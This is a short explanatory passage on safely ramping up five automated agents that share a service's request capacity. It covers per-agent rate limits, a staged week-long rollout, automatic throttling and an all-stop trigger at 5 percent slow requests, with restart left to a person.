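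Subtracting the peak from the lowest threshold assumes that the busiest moment comes when the service is weakest. This is cautious if the two are unrelated, but less so if traffic peaks while a backup is running. The five agents share the 250, so each gets 50. That limit includes the agent's own retries, so failed requests can't push its traffic above 50.

The first agent runs for a full day at each of its three rates, and then one more agent joins each day. A day covers the usual cycle of traffic and gives slow queues time to fill. The process takes a week and would reveal a large mistake, such as a database limit that the tests missed. But at 95 percent confidence, seven days without trouble can't rule out trouble on as many as 35 percent of days. The agents also spend most of that week below their full combined rate.

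Once they are running, each agent halves its request rate whenever more than 1% of its requests in a minute are slow. If the share reaches 5% for any agent, all five stop, because the others may have the same flaw and a small reduction may not end a cascading failure. They also stop if the response-time records go missing, since logs can fail during an outage. Only a person can restart them, so someone makes one decision per incident instead of giving hundreds of approvals a day.

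The 5 percent trigger is a judgement, but the operators can check it by continuing each load test until the service fails. If the service goes from 5 percent slow requests to failure in less than a minute in any of the 19 tests, the rule acts too late, and the operators would need a lower trigger or more frequent checks.
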